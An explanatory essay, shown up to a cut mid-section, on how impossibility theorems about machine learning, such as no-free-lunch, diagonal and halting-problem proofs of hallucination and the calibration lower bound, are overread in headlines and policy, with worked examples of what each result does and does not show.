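# How impossibility theorems about machine learning are overread in public and policy debate

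## What does an impossibility theorem about machine learning say, and what does it leave open?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing satisfying certain assumptions can have a certain property. For example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Machine learning, in which programs derive rules from examples, now has many such results. Mathematicians have proved that, under stated conditions, language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) must sometimes produce falsehoods, some measures of fairness cannot all hold at once, and no program can check every other program. Journalists, companies and officials quote these theorems, often as if they gave the failure rate of products on sale. Overreading a theorem means taking it to say more than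 it proves, usually by dropping an assumption or by turning "sometimes" into "often".

One theorem made the trip from paper to headline in two weeks of September 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that for every training distribution free of errors, and for every base model,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Computerworld's headline was *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws* (2025). A hallucination, in ordinary use, is a plausible falsehood in a language model's output. The misclassification rate is how often the model goes wrong when someone uses its probabilities to sort valid statements from erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration.

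The public retelling of the result left out its restriction to base models. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had post-training, the further training that shapes its behaviour and turns it into an assistant. The public uses assistants. Kalai and colleagues head one of their paragraphs "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models".

The subtracted terms were dropped too. If they add up to more than the term before them, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out, since an error rate can't fall below zero. Whether they do depends partly on δ, and so on calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted things occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. Finally, calling hallucination "inevitable" ignores abstention, which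 means answering "I don't know" or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and abstains on everything else.

### The parts of a theorem

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy, traces impossibility theorems to a contradiction among stated goals. The result therefore depends on exactly how those goals are stated, and a reader has to identify the objects the theorem covers, its assumptions, its quantifiers and its conclusion.

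An impossibility theorem may cover all base models, all learning algorithms or all computer programs, and a result about one class need not apply to another. The theorem's assumptions show how its conclusion might be avoided. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), a philosophical paper on "no-go" results, likens these assumptions to the dials of a combination lock. Its example is a forest service that wants to combine people's preferences and runs into Arrow's theorem. The theorem remains true, but the service can revise an assumption that does not fit its case, look for an unstated one, or change its goal.

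The order of quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is", affects what a theorem means. "For every lock there is a key that opens it" is a weaker claim than "there is a key that opens every lock". *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every computable language model hallucinates, in the sense that for every model there is a ground-truth function on which it errs. (A ground-truth function is the rule that fixes the correct answer to every input in a formal setup.) The proof takes the model first and then builds a function to contradict it. If a computable function is fixed in advance instead, a program that computes it gets every answer right.

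A theorem's conclusion needs the closest reading, because most overreading happens there. Many theorems concern the worst case, which is the input or target on which a system does worst, however rare it is. An error rate is the share of answers that are wrong on a stated set of questions. To work out an error rate from a worst case, a reader needs the input distribution, which is how often each possible input occurs in use. Suppose a translation program garbles exactly one sentence. The worst case is the same wherever the program is used, but the error rate depends on how often users submit that sentence. If they submit it once in ten million requests, the error rate is 0.00001%. If a hospital has printed the sentence on a form and submits it all day, the error rate there is close to 100%.

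An error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how it treats "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models had similar accuracy, 22% and 24%, but their error rates were 26% and 75% because the first abstained on 52% of the questions and the second on 1%.

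A proof that errors exist also doesn't prove that they are common. Even infinitely many errors can be a vanishing share of all cases, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven among the first million whole numbers. An inexact answer can also be close. No fraction equals the square root of two, but 99/70 is within one part in ten thousand, which is accurate enough for carpentry. Xu and colleagues count a model as hallucinating if it differs from the ground-truth function on even one input, so their definition treats a model with a single wrong answer the same as one that gets everything wrong.

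Five questions bring back most of what a headline drops.

1. Which systems does the theorem cover?
2. On which inputs or targets does failure occur?
3. How large is the failure?
4. What does the proof assume, including unproved conjectures? (A conditional theorem holds only if some unproved conjecture is true.)
5. What does the key word mean formally?

### A small theorem worked through

The no-free-lunch theorem, from Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), is short enough to check by hand, and people have overread it for decades. It covers every learner, meaning every procedure that takes labelled examples and predicts labels for other inputs. Wolpert uses "error" in a narrow sense. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists the conditions: the labels contain no noise, error is the share of wrong labels, and only inputs outside the training set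 count.

Suppose a filter labels messages as wanted (0) or spam (1). Its training messages were all wanted, and three messages remain, which can be labeled in eight ways. Learner A continues the pattern and guesses 000. Learner B guesses the opposite, 111. Learner C guesses 010. The table gives the number of correct guesses out of three.

| Correct labels | A (000) | B (111) | C (010) |
|---|---|---|---|
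| 000 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 001 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average, all eight equally likely** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Average, 000 at 65% and the rest at 5% each** | **80%** | **20%** | **60%** |

Each column adds up to 12 correct guesses out of 24. A cleverer learner could not do better, because each message is spam in four of the labellings and wanted in the other four, so either guess is right half the time. More training data does not help either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) labellings fit the data, and each label is correct for a given unseen input in k^(n−m−1) of them, so every guess has a one in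 k chance of being right.

The paper's example shows how counterintuitive this result is. An unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible values. Yet almost anyone would guess that the function sends 0 to 0.

Wolpert applied this result to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several methods on held-back examples and keeping the best. Loosely speaking, cross-validation loses to "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst method, on as many targets as it wins.

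The 50% tie comes from giving the eight labellings equal weight. In the last row of the table, the labelling 000 is more likely than the others. A then scores 80% and B scores 20%, though the learners and the labellings are unchanged.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems do not come with equal weights. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Random labels almost never have a short description. By the bound they cite, the chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in 500,000. They then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including tables and two standard image collections. Most of the labels shrank well below the length that random ones would need, and on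 the image collections this was enough to reject equal weighting with extremely high confidence. They also rearranged tabular data, on subjects such as airline delays, into pictures with no meaningful spatial layout and trained an image-recognition network on them. The network did well, which suggests that quite different problems share some structure.

A related theorem has the same dependence. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that a search algorithm's better performance on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested this on problems small enough to enumerate completely, measuring how soon each algorithm first reached the lowest value. Under uniform sampling, the algorithms tied, as predicted. Sroka then built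 two new problem sets from sums and differences of the same functions, and on these the algorithms had stable rankings.

Another version of the no free lunch theorem doesn't average over tasks. As Goldblum and colleagues report it, for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly while some other learner does perfectly. This is a worst-case claim in which the bad task depends on the learner, and the theorem doesn't establish how often such tasks come up in practice. Textbook proofs of this kind also often assume evenly spread inputs, which can be false. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that the original theorem no longer holds once the inputs are known to be sufficiently uneven, and gives a modified version for that case.

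Goldblum and colleagues come close to calling the theorem irrelevant, arguing that it should play no part in discussions of how to build models. That seems right about how well models perform, but too strong about what justifies expecting them to perform well. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies equally to using past problems to learn which problems to expect. After any number of solved problems, every possible next problem is still consistent with the record, and equal weighting favours none of them. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which creatures survive each day only if their inborn function gives the right answer. If the initial population is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. A learner therefore needs some preference from the start, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue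 for one toward short programs, close to what Goldblum and colleagues find in neural networks. The theorem establishes that no learner beats chance without some bias about which problems it will face. It leaves open how learners differ in other senses, which Wolpert discussed in a companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996).

The theorem has since entered the argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do whatever a person can. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task, because no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem has some force against a definition that broad, but they also call generality intractable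 in practice, which the theorem alone does not show. An algorithm that is not the best on every problem can still be good on all the problems anyone has. They add that a finite energy budget spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That may be true, but the no-free-lunch proofs do not involve energy. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) argued about similar results in physics that a formal constraint becomes a prohibition only when someone interprets it for a particular question. Here the question is whether one system can handle the tasks people care about, and a uniform average over all possible tasks does not bear on that.

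Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already answered an earlier version of LeCun's argument. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it learns, but maintained that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His concession is about as much as the no free lunch theorem supports. His further claim rests on an argument about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which the theorem neither supports nor undermines. On the practical question of whether separate tasks need separate designs, the history of the field is better evidence than either theorem, and it mostly suggests that they don't. Goldblum and colleagues trace how vision and language tasks that once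 needed purpose-built systems came to be handled by neural networks, and then by a single architecture, the transformer.

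## Do the proofs that every language model hallucinates say how often?

These proofs don't show how often language models hallucinate. The best-known one shows that for every language model, somebody can define a set of correct answers that the model fails to reproduce. It doesn't involve probabilities, so it can't give an error rate. Other researchers have proved that enough good training data makes errors as rare as one likes, and that a program can learn to produce only valid statements as long as it doesn't have to produce all of them. These results are compatible because they use different definitions of hallucination.

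### A truth that contradicts every model on a list

Xu and colleagues set aside the question of what makes a statement true by working in a "formal world", where a ground-truth function f assigns every possible prompt exactly one correct output. They define a language model as any program that, given a string of text, always finishes and returns another string. The model trains on correct prompt-output pairs from f, with no limit on their number, and passes through a series of states: untrained, trained on one pair, trained on two, and so on. It hallucinates with respect to f if, in every one of these states, it gets at least one prompt wrong.

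These conditions favour the model. The training data are unlimited and error-free, and the training method can be any procedure a computer can carry out, so neither bad data nor a poor architecture can explain a failure.

For any set of models that a single program could list one after another, Theorem 1 in the paper shows that one computable function f makes every model hallucinate, in every state of training. Xu and colleagues note that all existing language models belong to such a set because they run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. It works the same way on a list of three models and three prompts.

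| | What is 2 + 2? | What is the capital of France? | Is a shark a fish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | Paris | Yes |
| Model B | 4 | **Paris** | Yes |
| Model C | 5 | Lyon | **Yes** |
| "Truth" | 5 | Lyon | No |

Changing each bold answer on the diagonal to something else gives the last row, the constructed "truth". Model A now disagrees with it on the first prompt, B on the second and C on the third, so all three hallucinate. The new answers can be absurd, as long as they are different. A and B, which answer every question correctly in the actual world, get none right against the constructed truth, while C goes from one right to two out of three.

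The same recipe works for an infinite list. The resulting f is computable, because the correct answer to the millionth prompt can be found by running the millionth model on it and changing the output. So there is a program that never errs in this world, but it isn't on the list. If somebody adds it, the recipe produces a new f that contradicts it too. Training doesn't help, because each state of each model has its own row.

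Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that one error per model could be negligible. In Theorem 2, they make the truth on the kth prompt differ from the outputs of the first k models, instead of only the kth. On the shark question, it would have to differ from the answers of A, B and C. The model in row k is then wrong on the kth prompt and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

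If this result described real use, each model would be right about a limited number of prompts and wrong about all the rest, which is far worse than any headline suggests. Nobody observes this, which is good evidence that the f in the proof is not the function that gives the correct answers to the questions people ask.

Theorem 3 applies the same reasoning to one model at a time, treating it as a list with a single entry, so the result covers every computable model. As a corollary, no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own output, because a model combined with its checks is also a program.

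### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues conclude that "hallucination of LLMs cannot be eliminated in the real world", reasoning that the formal world is part of the real one. Their theorem shows that for each model, there is some ground truth that the model fails to match. The conclusion, however, is about the particular ground truth that determines the correct answers to people's actual questions, and the theorem alone does not rule out a model that matches it. Reaching the conclusion requires assuming that people may ask for any computation. They come close to stating this assumption when they write that models will hallucinate "when used as general problem solvers".

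With that assumption the step mostly holds, because a prompt can describe any computation and every model has some it can't perform. But the examples show that the failures this includes need not involve false statements. One task is to list every string of n characters that can be made from two given characters. There are 2^n of them, so for n = 100 the list has more than 10^30 strings, and no person or machine will ever finish it. A model that replies that the list would be too long has said nothing false, but it has hallucinated under the formal definition.

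The same problem affects abstention generally. Xu and colleagues grant that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but under their definition "I don't know" is a mismatch wherever f gives another answer. Bowen Xu objects to this in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). He also objects to requiring a single correct output, since many sentences can express the same correct answer.

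Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) make a related complaint in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, that the definition is strict enough to make impossibility easy to prove. They compare the task to predicting the next item in a sequence of 0s and 1s from its beginning. If the rules allow either continuation, no predictor can be sure of the next item. This reasoning is close to the no-free-lunch argument and has the same weakness as a guide to practice.

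Xu and colleagues also concede that Theorem 3 does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as search engines, databases and calculators, because these supply information about the ground truth f that the training pairs do not. They may be conceding more than they need to. A model with a fixed calculator attached is still a program, so the proof's diagonal construction could produce a ground truth that contradicts the combined system. But that ground truth would count the calculator's correct arithmetic as wrong, and nobody would take such errors seriously.

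The paper also states that its result does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational capabilities. For a reader who wants to know why chatbots get things wrong, this is the most important point in the paper. A simple table of facts would be enough to give a correct date of birth or a reference to a real book, so the theorem does not explain why chatbots invent them.

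Later papers have tended to drop these limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal proof and concludes that however large or well trained a model becomes, "there will always exist specific queries on which it hallucinates". The proof does yield specific queries, but the model's answers to them are wrong only when judged against the function f, which is constructed to contradict the model. A reader of the quoted statement would naturally imagine questions with ordinary, known answers.

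### The argument from the halting problem

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live with This*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, based on the halting problem. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no single program can do this correctly for every program. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, writes that the three authors invoke Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model can't verify its own responses because its training data are incomplete, and then reduce detecting one's own hallucinations to the halting problem.

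*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose a language model always answered correctly when asked whether a program halts. A programmer could then write a short script that pastes any program into a prompt and reads off the model's answer. That script would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible, so the model must sometimes be wrong. It must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because a programmer could correct a finite number of mistakes with a lookup table and again solve the halting problem.

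This argument improves on the diagonal one because the correct answers aren't defined to suit the proof. A given program either halts or it doesn't. The argument's weakness is that it makes the model choose between two answers. A system could instead run the program for a minute, answer "it halts" if the program stops, and otherwise answer "I can't tell". It would never state a falsehood about halting, though it wouldn't always be useful. Bowen Xu similarly argues that problems with no solution, or with solutions that require too much computation, don't force a model into error.

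The point also applies to mathematics. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, give the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can correctly reply that the axioms don't settle it. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of research on hallucination, overlooks this possibility when it infers directly from the existence of undecidable propositions that hallucinations are inevitable.

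### Infinitely many errors that almost nobody meets

Suzuki and colleagues wrote their paper mainly as a reply to the diagonal argument, but they begin by strengthening it. They let a prompt have many acceptable outputs, and they construct a single truth on which every computable language model errs infinitely often, whereas the earlier theorems needed a new truth for each list or each model. No program can compute this single truth, since such a program would itself be a language model that never erred.

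Suzuki and colleagues then define the hallucination probability as the chance that a prompt drawn from the input distribution receives an unacceptable output, which is an ordinary error rate. They prove that there is a training method that, given enough good data, brings this rate as close to zero as desired, whatever the truth and the input distribution. "Good" means that the training prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that every training answer is acceptable. Because the training set is a random sample, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, though more data can bring that probability as close to one as desired.

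The error rate falls towards zero as data accumulate, even if nobody knows how long prompts tend to be. Working out in advance how much data will be enough, however, requires a guarantee such as "at least 99% of prompts have fewer than 500 characters", and a similar one for every other percentage.

Both theorems hold at once. Suppose, for example, that a model answers every prompt of up to 10,000 characters correctly and every longer prompt incorrectly. Prompts have no maximum length, so the model errs on infinitely many inputs and answers only finitely many correctly. If one prompt in a million exceeds 10,000 characters, its error rate is one in a million. If better training raises the limit to a length that only one prompt in a billion exceeds, the error rate falls a thousandfold, but the model still errs on infinitely many inputs, so the diagonal theorem holds in both cases.

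Suzuki and colleagues argue that engineers already treat errors of this kind as negligible, and they cite Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, a foundation of data compression. For example, a sensor might report 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, with each report independent of the others. A record of 1,000 reports could be any of 2^1000 sequences, but more than 99% of the time it contains at most 130 ones, and fewer than 2^558 sequences do. An engineer can therefore give each of those sequences its own 558-bit code. Almost all the possible sequences are left without a code, but the system loses fewer than one record in a hundred. With longer records, the share of records lost shrinks towards zero and the code gets closer to Shannon's limit of about 469 bits per thousand reports.

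The comparison does not establish what users should accept, which Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge depends on the application. A service that answers a billion prompts a day with one error per million still gives a thousand wrong answers a day. Someone who wants the model to fail can also seek out the rare prompts and submit them, so that the inputs no longer follow the distribution the guarantee depends on.

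### How much data, and from which world?

The positive theorem is as idealised as the negative one. Suzuki and colleagues prove it with an algorithm they call a rote memoriser. It stores every training prompt with its answer, repeats that answer when given the same prompt, and returns a blank for anything else. It works because very long prompts are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough sample will include nearly everything users are likely to ask.

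The difficulty is obtaining a "large enough" training set. Suppose that prompts use 27 symbols, the letters and a space, and that 99.5% of them have at most 20 characters. Under the bound in their proof, a 99% chance of an error rate below 1% requires about 10^34 training examples. No archive of text is close to that size, and real prompts are much longer.

A better algorithm would not preserve the guarantee with too little training data. Suzuki and colleagues use a version of the no-free-lunch theorem to show that, when the amount of data is below a threshold that also grows exponentially with length, every training method has some truth and some input distribution on which it errs at least half the time on average. They add that real language models don't need this much data. The amounts are so large because the theorem must cover every conceivable truth, including ones with no pattern.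 A system that has learned addition can answer 14,159 + 26,535 without having seen that sum before, but a rote memoriser cannot. Any realistic guarantee will need assumptions about the structure of language, which Suzuki and colleagues avoid because they want to answer the diagonal argument on its own terms.

Their stronger claim is that when hallucinations do cause trouble, the data or the algorithm is to blame, not an innate limit from computability theory. The argument supports this, but it doesn't show that the trouble is easy to fix, since "enough data" may mean more than the world contains.

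Bowen Xu doubts that more data would be enough even then. The theorem assumes that the prompts in training and in use come from the same distribution, which he calls a closed world. Real systems face an open world, where the future may differ from the past and new tasks keep appearing. He borrows Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that is fed at the same hour every day and expects this to go on, until one day it is slaughtered. More data about earlier mornings would not have helped the turkey predict this.

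Bowen Xu's conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because he counts only two kinds of error as hallucinations. He classes errors caused by a changed world, such as giving Chang'an as the capital of China, as outdated knowledge. The first kind of hallucination, false memorisation, contradicts something in the training data, and further training can correct it. The second, false generalisation, extends past experience in a plausible but wrong way, and Xu considers it inevitable, drawing on the no-free-lunch theorem. A model that answered "I don't know" to every new question would avoid these errors, but it would be a database and not an intelligent system. Training a second model to catch the mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, since the second model has to generalise too.

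This is the kind of argument about induction that David Hume made in the eighteenth century, and it applies to people as much as to machines. It shows that nothing guarantees correct generalisation, but not that errors will be common, or even that one will occur in a given period of use. A bridge has no logical guarantee against collapse either. Bowen Xu himself accepts that in sufficiently restricted settings, more data and careful optimisation can often make hallucinations rare or negligible.

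### Valid output without complete knowledge

Another group of theorems starts from a different task. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. The learner gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. It had to identify the language in E. Mark Gold's 1967 version of the game, but here it only has to produce new strings that belong to the language.

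An example adapted from their paper shows that producing new members of a set can be easy even when identifying the set is impossible. The candidates are the whole numbers from 0 up, from −1 up, from −2 up and so on, together with the set of all whole numbers. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The adversary then reveals −1 and carries on with larger numbers until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then reveals −2, and so on forever. Every whole number eventually appears, so the right answer was "all whole numbers", and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. But the learner can always produce a new member by naming the number one higher than the highest so far, which is correct whichever candidate the adversary picked.

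Gold and later Dana Angluin showed that identification fails for most interesting lists of languages, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation succeeds for every list. After some finite number of examples, every later output is new and valid. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the algorithm, which at each step keeps a sequence of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and takes its output from a candidate far down the sequence. Eventually the true language joins the sequence, and every candidate after it lies inside it, so any string from those candidates is valid.

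Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a program can stop hallucinating altogether, even when an adversary chooses the examples. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, because the program may produce any valid string and need not match one prescribed output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend their result to the case where the adversary supplies a prompt and the program has to continue it. The guarantee is limited in practice because, in general, the program can't determine when it has made its last mistake.

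The learner also avoids invalid strings by producing only part of the language. In the example, it names ever larger numbers and never a negative one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their general algorithm tends to narrow its output in this way, and they asked whether it had to. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it does for a large class of generators, including any system that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as present language models do. Whenever a list of languages makes identification impossible, no generator in this class can both avoid every invalid string and cover every valid one. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju later found a list for which no generator of any kind can do both.

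In the number example, suppose the adversary has revealed several numbers, the lowest of which is −3. Those numbers don't determine whether −4 is in the language, so a learner that produces −4 may be producing a number outside the language, and one that never produces it may be leaving part of the language out.

Kalavasis and colleagues show, in their informal wording, that a language model with breadth must hallucinate. They define both terms strictly. A model hallucinates if it could ever produce one invalid string, however small the probability, and it lacks breadth if there is any valid string it could never produce. For generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing, they show that the impossibility holds even if the generator may omit any finite number of valid strings. But few users need an assistant that can produce every true sentence. Kalavasis and colleagues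 also remark that a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates but is useless. The practical question is how much breadth a model must give up to avoid hallucinating, and they leave it open. They report that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei have since devised an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

In this paper, "rate" means how quickly the chance of failure falls as the training set grows, not the share of answers that are wrong.

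Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the trade-off between validity and breadth disappears, for every countable list of languages, if the learner sees both valid and invalid strings, labelled as such. In the number game, learning that −4 does not belong would settle what the learner should do. They take the result as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, in which people mark outputs the model should avoid. The theorem does support this, but only indirectly, because it assumes that every invalid string eventually appears with a correct label, and human feedback covers only a small sample.

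### Detecting hallucinations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies the same framework to a detector, a program that checks whether a language model hallucinates. The language now stands for all true statements. The detector sees true statements one by one and can check whether the model is able to produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

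Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector given only true statements can succeed exactly when identification is possible, which it rarely is. Suppose a model can produce every whole number. It hallucinates if the true language is "from −3 up", but not if it is "all whole numbers". A detector that has been given nothing below −3 can't distinguish the two cases, because −4 might not have come up yet.

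With labelled errors, detection becomes possible for every countable list. The detector simply checks whether the model can produce any of the statements labelled false so far, and reports that the model hallucinates once it finds one. If the model does produce falsehoods, one of them eventually appears with its label. Until then the detector reports that the model does not hallucinate, so only a report of hallucination is final. A clean report may only mean that the detector hasn't yet received a labelled example of a falsehood the model produces.

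The theorem concerns a single verdict on the model as a whole, reached after an unlimited time, although the title suggests a tool that flags a chatbot's false answers as it gives them. A model with one false statement among all its possible outputs gets the same verdict as one that is wrong constantly. The theorem does not rule out a tool that judges individual answers correctly most of the time. Karbasi and colleagues suggest that detection must be harder in practice than in their framework, because real statements are not always clearly true or false. That may be so for perfect detection, but the framework has no measure of success for imperfect detection, which is all that most users need.

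### A conditional obstruction inside the model

Karpowicz's paper has the word "impossibility" in its title, but it makes the most carefully limited claim of the group. He treats a language model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. He then requires four things at once: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the combined answer shows no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component takes part, and the answer is the best the available knowledge allows. In the auction model, these requirements conflict when all the components share some relevant fact and compete to assert it. In a second model, where the components state probabilities, the requirements conflict when the components assign different probabilities to the word that actually came next.

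Karpowicz calls these conditions switches, and in the models he examines, turning the switch off removes the impossibility. A third version, for the transformer architecture, has no such switch under his chosen method of accounting for confidence. However, the size of the discrepancy in that version depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts, and a different division changes it without changing the output. His theorems establish excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer as easily as a wrong one, and he states that they do not prove that an answer must be false. They could at most help to explain why a model sounds surer than it should.

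### What a rate would require

An error rate depends on the input distribution. Xu and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and Karbasi and colleagues leave frequencies out by design because they want results that hold in the worst case. Karbasi and colleagues mention as future work a detector that reports whether the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold, which would be a step towards a rate. Suzuki and colleagues do include an input distribution, but their theorem shows only that the rate can approach zero with unlimited data, and a company can't use it to calculate the rate for a model it has already trained. There is a lower bound on the error rate of calibrated base models, but it comes from statistics, not the theory of computation.

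## What does the statistical lower bound on hallucination require?

The bound applies only if the model's probabilities match its training text in one narrow sense and the facts are ones the model can't work out from other facts. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, pushes the probabilities towards this match, but post-training can undo it. A model without the match may have any error rate from zero to 100%. Unlike the diagonal proofs, this theorem gives a numerical bound, which depends on how often facts appear in the training data.

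### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the first version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from any rule. One example is a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that has learned English well will rate many such sentences as plausible, and almost all of them are false. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, because it can learn the rules.

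Kalai and Vempala make the setting easy for the model. The training documents contain no falsehoods and at most one fact each, the world never changes, and no prompt is misleading. The remaining difficulty is that some facts are missing from the training data. They estimate how many with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species she recorded only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is 12%. If she picked one of the 100 records at random, there would be a 12% chance that its species didn't appear among the other 99, and her next bird is in much the same position as that record.

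In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how often fresh text from the same source would contain a fact that the model hasn't seen. A model that imitates the source closely will produce unseen statements about that often. Since it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of these statements will be false. With n training documents, Kalai and Vempala prove that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

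hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

For example, if half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it describes.

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala also give a looser version. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model could learn their habits and make fewer errors. The factor of 300 also limits the result. It has little effect when falsehoods outnumber facts by billions to one, but a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The third term is then about 0.82, so the bound would not rule out any hallucination rate unless more than 82% of the birthdays appeared only once.

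The theorem also doesn't account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Books and articles usually appear many times in a large collection of text, because authors and publishers advertise them, so few of them are facts seen only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may come from a model's limited capacity, and that looking references up in a database could prevent them.

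In an earlier abstract, Kalai and Vempala called hallucination "necessary" for models that meet their calibration condition. Their later abstract describes a lower bound on the hallucination rate, and they warn in the introduction that the result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

### Writing and judging

In a September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts, abstention and all kinds of errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues kept the theorems in the version published in Nature in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

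The extension starts from the observation that any model that can write can also judge. To decide whether a statement is valid, one can look up the probability that the model gives it and call it valid if that probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this judge on a mixture. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors, picked uniformly at random. The threshold is 1/|E|, with |E| again the number of erroneous statements, and the preprint's bound is

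err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the model's error rate, |V| is again the number of valid statements, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the misclassification rate, the share of test items that the judge gets wrong. The term δ covers the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

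The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The test gives it half of 1/|E|, so the error counts at least twice as much in the model's writing as in the test. If the judge rejects valid statements, the model gives each of them at most 1/|E|, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. But if δ is small, the model must give the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does, and whatever part of that doesn't go to valid statements goes to errors.

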